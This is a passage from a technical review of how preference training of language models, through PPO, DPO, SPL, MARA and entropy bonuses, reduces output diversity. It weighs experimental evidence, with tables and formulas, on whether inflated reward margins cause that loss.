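The distribution-sampling study allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap between base and aligned models persists when both get the same prompt. Its main comparison gave the base model three worked examples and the aligned model a chat template. Qwen2.5-7B's average distance from the targets was 0.203 before instruction tuning and 0.540 after. In a separate run, both versions received the worked examples without a template, and the distances were 0.198 and 0.459, so about three quarters of the increase remained. For the SFT version of OLMo 2, the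 prompt made almost no difference. These figures measure errors on artificial sampling tasks, so they don't show how much would remain for stories or advice.

### What a higher temperature can recover

If an aligned model still gives some probability to a good but rare answer, a higher temperature should make that answer appear more often. But it also raises the probability of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens. Suppose one good next token has a probability of 98%, another has 1%, and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over 100,000 bad ones.

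| T | Common good token | Rare good token | All bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 85% | 1.9% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 1.5% | 68% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.3% | 97% |

As temperature rises, the rare good token gains a little probability at first, then loses probability to the bad tokens. Top-p sampling can remove many of the bad tokens, but at T = 1 a threshold of 0.95 would also remove the rare good one.

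*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument using precision, the share of a model's output that is acceptable, and recall, the share of acceptable outputs that the model can produce. The paper proves that both have upper limits at high temperatures, and that these limits are lower when fewer texts are acceptable. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, it estimated that 0.03% of the vocabulary was enough to cover 90% of the next-token probability.

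One study tested Llama 3.1 models on CodeContests at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. It approximated recall as the share of problems solved in 100 attempts minus the share solved in one. As the temperature rose, this measure increased little or not at all, then fell. Story writing followed the same pattern. In a simpler task, producing correct multiplications, recall rose clearly at first but eventually dropped to zero.

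Changing the training loss worked better than changing the temperature. After ordinary fine-tuning on stories, a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model had a precision of 81.4% and a recall of 8.9%. With a loss designed to favor recall, recall rose to 12.6% while precision stayed almost the same, at 81.3%. These results show that a model trained to cover more answers can offer variety that a higher temperature does not restore. They do not show what correcting inflated margins would do, because Verine and colleagues changed a likelihood loss rather than a preference reward.

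### Controls for comparing models

To attribute a loss of diversity to training, researchers need to rule out several other differences between the models:

- All models should receive the same prompt format. Testing each one both with and without a template would show how much of the loss depends on the template.
- Temperature and truncation should match, and at least one comparison should use T = 1 without truncation, since only those settings sample the trained distribution itself.
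- A temperature sweep should show diversity and quality together. If a margin control gives no more diversity than a higher temperature at the same quality, users could have obtained that benefit without retraining. Slocum and colleagues compare DPO with their own method in this way.
- Answers should have similar lengths, or the analysis should adjust for length.
- Quality should match as well, because broken or irrelevant answers can make a model look diverse.

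Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, show how much the last control can matter. They gave Llama models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. By code embeddings alone, the Llama 3.1 base model looked most diverse, but very few of its programs ran without errors. The researchers then ran the programs and counted two valid ones as different only if their outputs differed. On this measure, which scores a pair of broken programs as zero, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base or SFT models.

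Their score is still too high for a mixture of valid and broken programs, because it counts a valid program and a broken one as different. Sixteen copies of one valid program and 16 broken programs would score 0.52 out of 1. When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, the ranking reversed, and preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models. Preference training had increased the number of valid programs but made them more alike.

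## Experiments that change reward scale or KL strength in reinforcement learning

To test the inflation hypothesis cleanly, researchers would run reinforcement learning twice from the same SFT model, using rewards that rank every answer in the same order but differ in the size of the margins. They would then compare the two trained models at equal quality with the same sampling settings. Researchers have more often varied the KL coefficient β, added a bonus for variety or replaced the rewards of good answers, each of which changes something besides the margins.

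### PPO and best-of-N from the same SFT model

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the diversity of a model's summaries before and after PPO. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and ran PPO from the SFT model with a KL coefficient of β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The PPO model had much lower EAD and SBERT diversity than the SFT model, but NLI diversity barely differed.

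They repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older model family, and PPO removed most of the per-prompt diversity at every size. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 6.7 billion parameters. "Different posts" means the measure compares one summary from each of many posts.

| Measure | SFT | PPO | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, same post | 0.79 | 0.07 | Not tabulated |
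| SBERT, same post | 0.45 | 0.06 | Not tabulated |
| EAD, different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| SBERT, different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

An SBERT diversity of 0.06 means the model wrote nearly the same summary every time. PPO started from the SFT model and both were sampled with the same settings, so the reinforcement-learning stage must have caused the loss of diversity. This loss could have happened without inflated margins, because at β = 0.05 even an accurate 80/20 margin gives odds of about a trillion to one at the analytic optimum.

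The result may also hold only for short texts. In initial tests on instruction-following models, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity, and they suspect their measures work poorly on long answers.

The last column of the table shows best-of-N sampling from the SFT model. It serves as a control because it depends only on the order of the rewards, so doubling every margin would leave the output unchanged. If best-of-N reduces diversity, the cause is the ranking and not the size of the margins.

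The ranking alone can remove a lot of variety. Suppose the SFT model gives two answers with equal probability. The lower-ranked one is chosen only if all N candidates happen to be that answer, which has a probability of 6% for N = 4 and 0.0015% for N = 16. The loss is smaller with long texts, because the candidates nearly always differ. If every response is individually rare and has its own reward, the KL divergence between the best-of-N distribution and the SFT model is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.84 nats for N = 16. An SFT model with 1,000 equally likely answers would then keep the equivalent of about 160, whereas PPO with a small β has no such limit.

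In the LLaMA experiment, best-of-16 summaries beat human-written ones more often than PPO summaries did, as judged by GPT-4. Across different posts, they were also about as diverse as the SFT model's summaries, or more diverse, on EAD and SBERT. Good summaries therefore did not depend on the size of the reward margins. But Kirk and colleagues tabulate best-of-N diversity only across different posts, where PPO also lost little diversity, which leaves no control for repeated answers to the same post, where PPO lost the most.

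Even a large gap in per-prompt diversity between PPO and best-of-N would not isolate the effect of reward margins, because PPO also adds sampling noise, clipping and an approximate KL penalty. It would be fairer to choose N so that both methods reach the same quality, then measure the diversity of several selected summaries for each post.

### Raising the KL coefficient

Kirk and colleagues also trained PPO models with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Larger values gave less per-prompt diversity and generally worse summaries. One would expect diversity to rise toward the SFT level, because at the analytic optimum a larger β always means a smaller KL divergence from the SFT model.

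This counts equally against inflated margins and accurate rewards with a small β, because both explanations predict that a stronger penalty preserves variety. But the models trained with the largest β were probably far from their analytic optimum. One possible reason is that this PPO implementation normalized the advantages, which include the KL penalty. When β is large, the noisy penalty estimates dominate the signal, and normalization keeps the updates at full size. Kirk and colleagues did not test this or any other explanation.

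A more recent experiment, in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. It trained Gemma-2B using PPO with the KL coefficient β at 0.05 and 0.075, and the larger value gave more diverse answers but a lower reward. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.8 to 1.0 also increased diversity, but by less than the change in β. Temperature does not alter the reward model's margins, so at least some of the diversity depends on how training proceeds.

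Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 has the same analytic optimum as multiplying every reward by two thirds. For two answers that start out equally likely, accurate rewards would give the preferred one these probabilities:

| Preference | β = 0.05 | β = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 83% | 74% |
| 55/45 | 98% | 94% |
| 80/20 | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Such a small change in β should therefore matter only if responses are nearly tied or training stops well short of the optimum. Sun and colleagues observed an increase in diversity, which suggests that at least one of these conditions held. Inflated margins could matter in either case.

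In another pair of their models, the one trained with a smaller β also lost more diversity. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with β = 0.05 and Llama-3.2-3B with β = 0.1, using the same reward model for both. PPO reduced SBERT diversity on Reddit summaries by 33% in the smaller model and 23% in the larger one. On UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, the reductions were 37% and 25%. But the two models also differ in size and started from different SFT checkpoints, so β may not explain the difference.

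### Why a larger β is not the same as smaller rewards

Doubling β and halving the rewards lead to the same optimum, but the policy changes differently during training because the KL penalty has little effect early on. The table shows the probability of the preferred answer at training time 2 and in the limit. These values come from applying the earlier idealized natural-gradient formula to two initially equally likely answers with an 80/20 preference.

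| Change | At time 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0.1) | 92.5% | 99.9999% |
| β doubled | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| Rewards halved | 77.8% | 99.9% |

The two changed runs are converging to the same policy, but researchers who stopped all three runs at time 2 would conclude that reward scale matters and β hardly does. A KL sweep that shows little effect is therefore weak evidence against a role for margins.

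Diversity does not necessarily keep falling during training. When Sun and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on summaries, the share of distinct word sequences dropped early in PPO and then stayed low until training ended at step 4,640, which looks more like a stable level than a slow drift toward a single answer.

The KL penalty also counteracts policy drift unrelated to reward margins. If random sampling makes one of two equally rewarded answers more common, a larger β counters the drift, whereas shrinking the rewards leaves the margin between the answers at zero. Raising β can therefore restore diversity even when reward margins did not cause the loss.

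A KL penalty does not reliably prevent collapse, since nearly every ordinary run in GX-Chen and colleagues' task of choosing between 1 and 2 collapsed despite having one.

### Rescaling rewards in molecule generation

GX-Chen and colleagues changed the reward scale more directly in experiments on drug discovery. They used an established algorithm, REINVENT, to train chemical language models, which write molecules as strings of characters. REINVENT multiplies each molecule's reward by a coefficient σ and adds the result to the molecule's log-probability under the original model. The sum is the target log-probability for training, up to a constant, so σ plays the role of 1/β.

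Rewards ranged from 0 to 1 and combined predicted binding to a protein, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Every run could use up to 10,000 reward evaluations. The ALL-AMIDE task allowed only one type of chemical reaction, while SYNTH also allowed others.

The table covers unique molecules with a reward of at least 0.80. The last column gives "circles", the number of molecules that are all clearly dissimilar from one another.

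| Task | σ | Equivalent β | Good molecules | Average dissimilarity | Circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 128 | 0.008 | 6,569 | 0.766 | 67 |
| SYNTH | 256 | 0.004 | 6,618 | 0.756 | 57 |
| SYNTH | 512 | 0.002 | 6,746 | 0.752 | 55 |
| ALL-AMIDE | 128 | 0.008 | 5,433 | 0.768 | 35 |
| ALL-AMIDE | 256 | 0.004 | 5,544 | 0.768 | 34 |
| ALL-AMIDE | 512 | 0.002 | 5,334 | 0.776 | 33 |

Quadrupling the reward scale reduced the number of circles by 18% on SYNTH but made no clear difference on ALL-AMIDE. Because the ranking of molecules and the evaluation budget stayed fixed, this tests scale better than a comparison between algorithms does.

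The theory predicts small effects when σ is already this high. Even at σ = 128, a reward difference of 0.05 makes one molecule about 600 times as likely as another at the optimum, so larger margins can remove little more diversity. But the diversity measures cover all the good molecules found during a run, not repeated samples from the finished model. The rewards also came from chemistry software, so the margins could not have exaggerated human preferences.

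### Bonuses for entropy and novelty

Another way to preserve variety is to leave the learned reward alone and add a bonus for entropy. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy when the objective includes both a KL penalty with coefficient β and an entropy bonus with coefficient η:

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^( β/(β + η) ) · exp( r(y)/(β + η) )

An entropy bonus divides every reward margin by β + η instead of β, and it flattens the reference policy by raising its probabilities to a power below 1. Raising β weakens the margins but does not flatten the reference policy. An entropy bonus can therefore restore diversity even where the rewards are equal, so its success does not show that the original margins were too large.

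Sun and colleagues tested a related bonus in their method, CD-RLHF. A small additional network predicts the language model's next internal state from the current state and the chosen token, and the prediction error is used as the bonus. The language model receives the bonus only when it picks a token other than its most likely one, which happens at about 20% of positions. The bonus shrinks as the network learns to predict familiar text.

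The table shows SBERT diversity at temperature 1, with ten answers per prompt. The last column shows the share of the diversity lost during ordinary PPO that the bonus recovered.

| Dataset | Model | SFT | Ordinary PPO | With bonus | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Gemma-2B | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 18% |
| TL;DR | Gemma-7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6% |
| TL;DR | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 8% |
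| TL;DR | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 11% |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2B | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 40% |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-7B | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 48% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 17% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 41% |

The bonus never lowered the reward model's average score by more than 0.03, so the gains came without a clear loss in measured quality. The reward model and its margins were the same in both runs. Some of the lost variety can therefore return without correcting the margins, although most did not return here.

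The bonus restored diversity of wording more fully than diversity of meaning. On UltraFeedback, three of the four models had more distinct word sequences than their SFT versions, but all four still had lower SBERT diversity. This makes sense for a reward that depends on individual token choices. When GPT-4 compared pairs of summary sets, it judged the CD-RLHF set more diverse in 46% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model. With only 50 prompts per model, those rates are hard to distinguish from chance.

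When Sun and colleagues extended the bonus to every token, diversity on TL;DR stayed about the same and the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

They also compared CD-RLHF with an earlier method that combines an entropy bonus, weighted at 0.01, with a reward for low word overlap between samples. In most runs, the earlier method also rewarded low embedding similarity between samples. It improved SBERT diversity over ordinary PPO in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset and reduced it in the other four. Because this method applies several bonuses at once, these results do not isolate the effect of the entropy bonus.

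### MARA

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the method from GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the rewards of good answers directly. It needs a threshold that separates good answers from the rest. In each batch of samples, it then works as follows:

1. Among the answers above the threshold, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
2. Replace the reward of every other good answer y with r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).
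3. Leave all rewards below the threshold unchanged and train as usual.

The new reward cancels the higher probability that the reference policy assigns to common answers. Substituting it into the analytic optimum gives every good answer the same weight, π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β).

Suppose β = 0.1 and two answers clear the threshold. Answer A has a reference probability of 40% and a reward of 1.0, while B has a reference probability of 4% and a reward of 1.1. Ignoring answers below the threshold, the optimal policy under the original rewards gives A 79% and B 21%. MARA uses A as the anchor and raises B's reward to 1.23, which makes the two equally likely.

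In this example, MARA increased diversity by widening the reward margin from 0.10 to 0.23, whereas calibration would shrink an inflated margin toward people's actual preferences. MARA corrects for unequal reference probabilities and unequal rewards together, so a gain in diversity could come from either correction.

The next table separates the two in a hypothetical case where the reference policy splits 90/10 between two good answers, 55% of people prefer the more common answer, and β = 0.1.

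| Change | Common answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 0.08 |
| Rewards halved, or β doubled | 96.1% | 0.17 |
| Rewards made equal | 90.0% | 0.33 |
| Entropy bonus, η = 0.1 | 89.1% | 0.34 |
| MARA | 50.0% | 0.69 |

MARA adds about 0.62 nats. Removing the reward margin, which was accurate in this example, accounts for only 0.25 of that, and correcting the reference policy accounts for the other 0.37.

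The task of choosing between 1 and 2, which had no reward margin to remove, shows this in a trained model. Many MARA runs learned to produce the two numbers almost equally often, and they gave valid answers as often as runs with ordinary training. MARA did this by creating a small reward margin in favor of the number that the reference model produced less often. If the reference model produced 1 nine times as often as 2, the bonus for 2 at β = 0.01 would be only 0.02.

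GX-Chen and colleagues also tested MARA with a learned reward, in a chat experiment with Qwen3-1.7B. Here MARA's threshold for a good answer was an upper percentile of the sampled rewards rather than a fixed value. They evaluated the models on NoveltyBench prompts, sampling ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1, and scored quality with a separate reward model. "Reverse" is the usual KL penalty, which averages over the trained policy's samples, and "forward" averages over the reference policy's samples.

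| Training | Separate reward | EAD | Embedding diversity | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The closest comparison is between RLOO and MARA with reverse KL, because this version of MARA uses an RLOO-style algorithm. MARA scored higher on separate reward, EAD and the number of different answers, but each gain was less than twice the combined standard error. Embedding diversity did not recover at all. The forward-KL version has a clearer advantage in EAD and the number of different answers, but it changes the penalty as well as the rewards.

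This is mild evidence that inflated margins did not cause the fall in embedding diversity. MARA removes the effect of all reward differences among good answers, whether inflated or accurate, which should have restored some diversity if those differences had caused the loss. But the test may have been weak, because training sampled only five answers per prompt, and a high threshold would often leave few good answers to equalize. Margins between good and bad answers also stayed in place, and the initial loss was small.

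In the chemistry experiments, MARA found about 4% more good molecules than REINVENT at σ = 128 on both tasks. The advantage was not consistent at higher σ. At σ = 256 on ALL-AMIDE, MARA found 5,353 good molecules and REINVENT found 5,544.

### Clipping, bounding and calibrating rewards

Developers can also limit a learned reward before reinforcement learning begins. Different limits have very different effects, even if they never reverse a ranking. Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference policy, have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and β is 0.1. The analytic optimum then gives these probabilities:

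| Reward used in training | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: 3, 2, 0 | 99.995% | 0.005% | Under 0.001% |
| Halved: 1.5, 1, 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | Under 0.001% |
| Capped at 2: 2, 2, 0 | 50% | 50% | Under 0.001% |
| Logistic function: 0.95, 0.88, 0.50 | 67% | 33% | 0.7% |

Halving the rewards barely helps because β is so small. The cap restores an even split between the top two answers, but it also erases a margin of 1, which could reflect a real 73/27 preference. The logistic function keeps the answers in the same order and compresses differences most where the rewards are far from zero.

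The last two methods depend on which reward counts as zero, and Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. Adding 2 to every reward would leave the first two rows unchanged, but a cap at 2 would then make all three answers equally likely. Developers can set the zero point by subtracting the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. Neither of these two methods uses the share of people who prefer each answer, so a gain in diversity would not show that the original margins were inflated.

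Calibration targets inflation more directly, but earlier experiments with it did not measure output diversity. Leng and colleagues corrected their reward model and then measured the policy's stated confidence.

Fang and colleagues came closer to the ideal design by running PPO with both their soft-label and hard-label reward models, but they reported only answer quality. Researchers could test the inflation hypothesis without collecting more preference labels by sampling several answers per prompt from each policy, at a point in training where answer quality still matched, and comparing their diversity.

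## Experiments that change margin control in direct preference training

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it generates, so two runs with different reward scales soon learn from different answers. Direct preference training lets researchers start from the same SFT model, reuse the same preference pairs and change only the loss, which makes it easier to trace a difference in diversity to the loss.

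An ideal experiment would replace each label with the share p of people who preferred the response. If m is the implicit margin, the loss for a pair becomes

−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

This loss is smallest when m equals the log-odds of the preference. Training one model with it and another with majority labels would test for inflation directly, because β, the pairs and the starting model stay the same. The experiments below change the loss in other ways, and most alter more than the size of the margins. As in reinforcement learning, a new loss can also change how far the policy gets in a given number of steps.

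### Soft Preference Learning

The KL penalty combines two terms. It equals the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref), which is the average negative log-probability that the reference policy gives to the policy's samples, minus the policy's own entropy H(π). Ordinary preference training weights both terms by β. In Soft Preference Learning (SPL), Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, α, and maximize

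average of r(x, y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

This is the objective with an entropy bonus from the previous section, with α = β + η. The optimal policy is again proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp( r(x, y)/α )

Solving this for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that needs no separate reward model:

−log σ( α · log( π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) ) − β · log( π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻) ) )

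When α = β, the SPL loss is the DPO loss. Raising DPO's optimal policy to the power β/α gives SPL's optimal policy, so α/β acts as a global temperature on the DPO policy.

The table shows how often the optimal policy produces the preferred answer of two when the reference policy gives both equal probability, β is 0.1 and the margin is accurate.

| Preference | α/β = 1 (DPO) | α/β = 2 | α/β = 4 | α/β = 10 |
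|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 69% | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| 55/45 | 88% | 73% | 62% | 55% |
| 80/20 | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 97% | 80% |

At α = 1 (the last column), the policy matches people's preferences because SPL raises preference shares to the power 1/α instead of 1/β. SPL also keeps the reference policy's influence weak. In the earlier example, where the reference policy favors the unpopular answer by 99 to 1, SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.1 would give the popular answer 72% of the time. Ordinary training would give it 4% of the time at β = 1 and 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1.

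SPL makes the policy respond less strongly to every reward margin, whether or not the margin is inflated. Like any entropy bonus, it also flattens the reference policy. With α/β = 2, a 90/10 reference split between two equally rewarded answers becomes 75/25. A gain in diversity could therefore come from flattening the reference policy, from weakening the response to accurate margins, or from weakening the response to inflated ones.

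The two losses also start with different margins. DPO's implicit margin is initially zero for every pair, while SPL's is (α − β) times the log-ratio of the two responses under the reference policy. Suppose the preferred response is 30 nats less likely than the rejected one, perhaps only because it is longer. At α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, SPL starts with a margin of −3, so the factor σ(−margin) in the gradient is 0.95 instead of DPO's 0.5. SPL may therefore affect the length of answers as well as their variety.

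### SPL compared with a higher sampling temperature

Slocum and colleagues tested SPL on chat by training Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on HH-RLHF for 5,000 steps, with eight examples per step. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. They kept β at 0.1 and varied α/β from 1 to 11. For comparison, they sampled from the DPO model at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and at higher temperatures combined with three rules for discarding unlikely tokens.

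They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 held-out prompts and measured diversity by the distance between embeddings, how much the answers disagreed, and how varied their content was. GPT-4o-mini judged the last two. They measured quality by win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark, the score from a separate reward model, and cross-entropy under the reference policy.

SPL had a better trade-off curve than DPO with plain temperature scaling for all nine combinations of a diversity measure and a quality measure. It beat every sampling method in six of them. In the other three, DPO was competitive when sampling used rules for discarding tokens. Slocum and colleagues plot these results but don't tabulate them, so it is hard to say how much of the lost diversity SPL recovered.

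Their sample stories differed in quality. At a token temperature of 1.4, the DPO model's story about a doctor broke down into fragments of computer code. SPL with α/β = 2 wrote readable stories with different doctors and relatives, though some sentences were awkward. On 60 political statements, these two settings produced a similar spread of opinions, wider than ordinary DPO's, but SPL's answers were more coherent. Quality eventually fell under SPL too, but most of its answers made sense even at the highest setting.

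### Repeated attempts at mathematics

In the mathematics experiment mentioned earlier, Slocum and colleagues applied DPO and SPL to a Mistral-7B model after SFT on a chat dataset. They trained on UltraFeedback for one epoch, again with β = 0.1, and tested the models on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a harder benchmark. The last column of the table gives accuracy on a single attempt, and the other columns give the share of problems solved in at least one of 128 attempts.

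| Method | GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | MATH hard, 128 attempts | GSM8K medium, 128 attempts | GSM8K easy, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.8% | 28.0% | 85.3% | 34.2% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 54.1% | 30.6% | 80.2% | 26.4% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.2 | 21.7% | 21.3% | 63.9% | 15.6% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.1 | 58.3% | 29.2% | 81.1% | 24.3% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.2 | 43.1% | 31.9% | 74.4% | 21.9% |

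SPL produced 17% more distinct final answers than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH. The added diversity helped on hard problems, where a model needs to try several approaches, and hurt on easier ones. But the best SPL setting differed between the two benchmarks, and a token temperature of 1.1 achieved more than half of SPL's best gain on both sets of hard problems without any retraining. With min-p sampling added, which discards tokens far less likely than the top one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL on the hard MATH problems.

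These gains are unlikely to come from softening clear preferences. At α/β = 1.1, a margin that accurately reflects an 80/20 preference still gives odds of about 300,000 to 1. Flattening the reference policy could matter much more for long solutions, whose probabilities differ enormously. If two solutions have equal reward but their log-probabilities differ by 20 nats, a global temperature of 1.1 increases the rarer one's probability relative to the other about sixfold.

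### Results for SPL on other models

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* includes a less favorable test of SPL. It trained four instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback and sampled 16 answers to each MT-Bench prompt. The diversity score is the average of measures of wording, meaning and sentence structure. The paper calls its baseline RLHF, but the training was offline and apparently used DPO with β = 0.01.

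| Model | Diversity: start / baseline / SPL | Quality: start / baseline / SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3 / 40.4 / 42.7 | 6.00 / 6.30 / 6.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3 / 41.8 / 43.6 | 5.32 / 5.68 / 5.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 / 37.0 / 40.8 | 7.78 / 7.90 / 7.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 / 38.0 / 37.2 | 7.67 / 7.80 / 6.71 |

SPL increased diversity with little loss of quality on the two Qwen models, but lowered both on the larger Llama model. The paper proposes a competing method, so its authors had less reason to find good settings for SPL, but the results suggest that SPL needs tuning for each model.

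With SPL, three of the models produced more diverse output than their starting models. Weaker margins probably don't explain the increase, because shrinking every margin to zero would only return the optimal policy to the starting model. Flattening the reference policy could explain it, and on Llama-3.2-1B lower quality may have contributed too.

The competing method, QEMPO, provides a cleaner test of scale because its offline loss leaves out the reference policy:

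−log σ( (1/λ) · log( π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) ) )

At the optimum, the log-ratio of two responses is λ times their reward margin, so λ changes only how strongly margins affect the policy. Reducing λ tenfold on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 1,000 to 100, raised diversity by about 4%, from 41.8 to 43.6, while quality stayed at 6.3.

But these models must have stopped far from their optimum. Even at λ = 100, a 52/48 preference would give odds of about 3,000 to 1 at the optimum, yet every model in the sweep was more diverse than the starting model. The scale of the response affected how training proceeded, and the optimum alone could not have predicted the results.

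Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, extend SPL's separate entropy term to agents that fix software over many steps. They report more varied attempts than with standard preference training. In their analysis, the benefit arises because the entropy term favors correct solutions that the reference policy rarely produces over other correct solutions with the same reward. No margin separates these solutions, so the benefit would not depend on correcting inflated margins.

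### Replacing the KL penalty with other divergences

An earlier method weakened the response to margins by changing the penalty. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) generalized DPO to a family of penalties called f-divergences. Each penalty turns the ratio u = π/π_ref into a different implicit reward. The usual reverse KL gives β · log u, up to a constant, while forward KL gives −β/u.

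With forward KL, the implicit margin becomes

β · ( π_ref(y⁻)/π(y⁻) − π_ref(y⁺)/π(y⁺) )

This grows quickly as the rejected response becomes rare, so the policy can reach a large margin without pushing that response's probability close to zero. In the two-answer example with an accurate 80/20 margin and β = 0.1, the popular answer gets 96.5% of the probability instead of 99.9999%. Doubling the margin raises its share to 98.2%.

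Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH data with several divergences and sampled 25 responses per prompt. Accuracy in the table measures how well each model agreed with the human preference labels. Self-BLEU measures the overlap in wording between responses, so lower values mean more variety.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
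| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α-divergence, 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Diversity rose mainly where accuracy fell. Forward KL raised entropy by 6%, but the model ranked preference pairs only slightly better than chance, so its outputs may have stayed more varied because it learned less from the preferences. The comparison does not include the starting model's entropy, which is needed to measure how much diversity loss each divergence prevented.

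The same work tested calibration by using the trained policy to predict which response people had chosen. Calibration error grew during training, but it grew less with larger values of β. This is some evidence that DPO's implicit margins can become miscalibrated, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether correcting the miscalibration would restore diversity.

Later results are more encouraging about combining diversity with quality. Slocum and colleagues compared SPL with baselines that included these divergences and found it competitive or better across their measures. In the MARA chat experiment described earlier, the forward-KL version produced more kinds of answer than the reverse-KL version and also received a higher reward.

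### Losses that change each pair's target

The methods so far change how strongly the policy responds to preferences in general. Other losses change the implicit margin that training aims for on each pair:

- Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss mentioned earlier. Rho writes it as (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the policy's log-ratio for the pair minus the reference policy's. The implicit margin βh then has a target of 0.5 on every one-way pair, equivalent to 62% agreement.
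- Label smoothing works as it does for reward models. The loss is 1 − ε times the DPO loss for the given label plus ε times the DPO loss for the opposite label.
- A target margin γ applies the margin loss described earlier to DPO, which gives −log σ(βh − γ).

The table gives the implicit margin that minimizes each loss, depending on how the labels for a pair split.

| Loss | All labels agree | 80/20 split | 55/45 split |
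|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (accurate if labels match preferences) | No finite target | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| Target margin, γ = 1 | No finite target | 2.15 | 0.37 |

Most datasets have one label per pair, so the first column usually applies. IPO then treats near-ties and unanimous preferences the same way. It inflates the margin if fewer than 62% of people prefer the chosen response, and makes it too small if more do. Label smoothing has the same problem, but with a higher cap. A target margin makes inflation worse.

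A finite margin target does not guarantee varied outputs, because the policy's log-ratio still has to change by the target divided by β. At β = 0.1, reaching the target multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 150 under IPO and by about 3.5 billion under label smoothing with ε = 0.1.

Adaptive methods adjust the pressure during training. As Rho explains, β-DPO sets a new β for each batch:

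β_batch = β · ( 1 + k · (h̄ − h₀) )

Here h̄ is the average of h over the batch, h₀ is a threshold and k is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. When the policy already separates the responses in a batch widely, β is larger, so the batch changes the policy less. Starting from β = 0.1 with k = 0.5, an average 2 above the threshold doubles β to 0.2. An average 3 below the threshold lowers β to −0.05, and a negative β would train the policy to favor the rejected responses.

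Rho's own method, MADPO, adjusts each pair separately. It shrinks large margins and multiplies small ones by a coefficient above 1. With a maximum coefficient of 4, which he used in one test, a 55/45 preference could get a target margin of nearly 0.80, equivalent to a 69/31 preference. This inflates margins on near-ties, where inflation can do the most damage to diversity.

It also improved the measured quality of summaries. A language model compared the trained models' summaries with those of the starting model, and Rho calculated the net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The net win rate was 42% to 45% for DPO, 48% to 52% for a version of MADPO that only shrank large margins, and 80% to 83% for one that only enlarged small margins. Developers who choose a loss function by win rate could therefore get more inflated margins.

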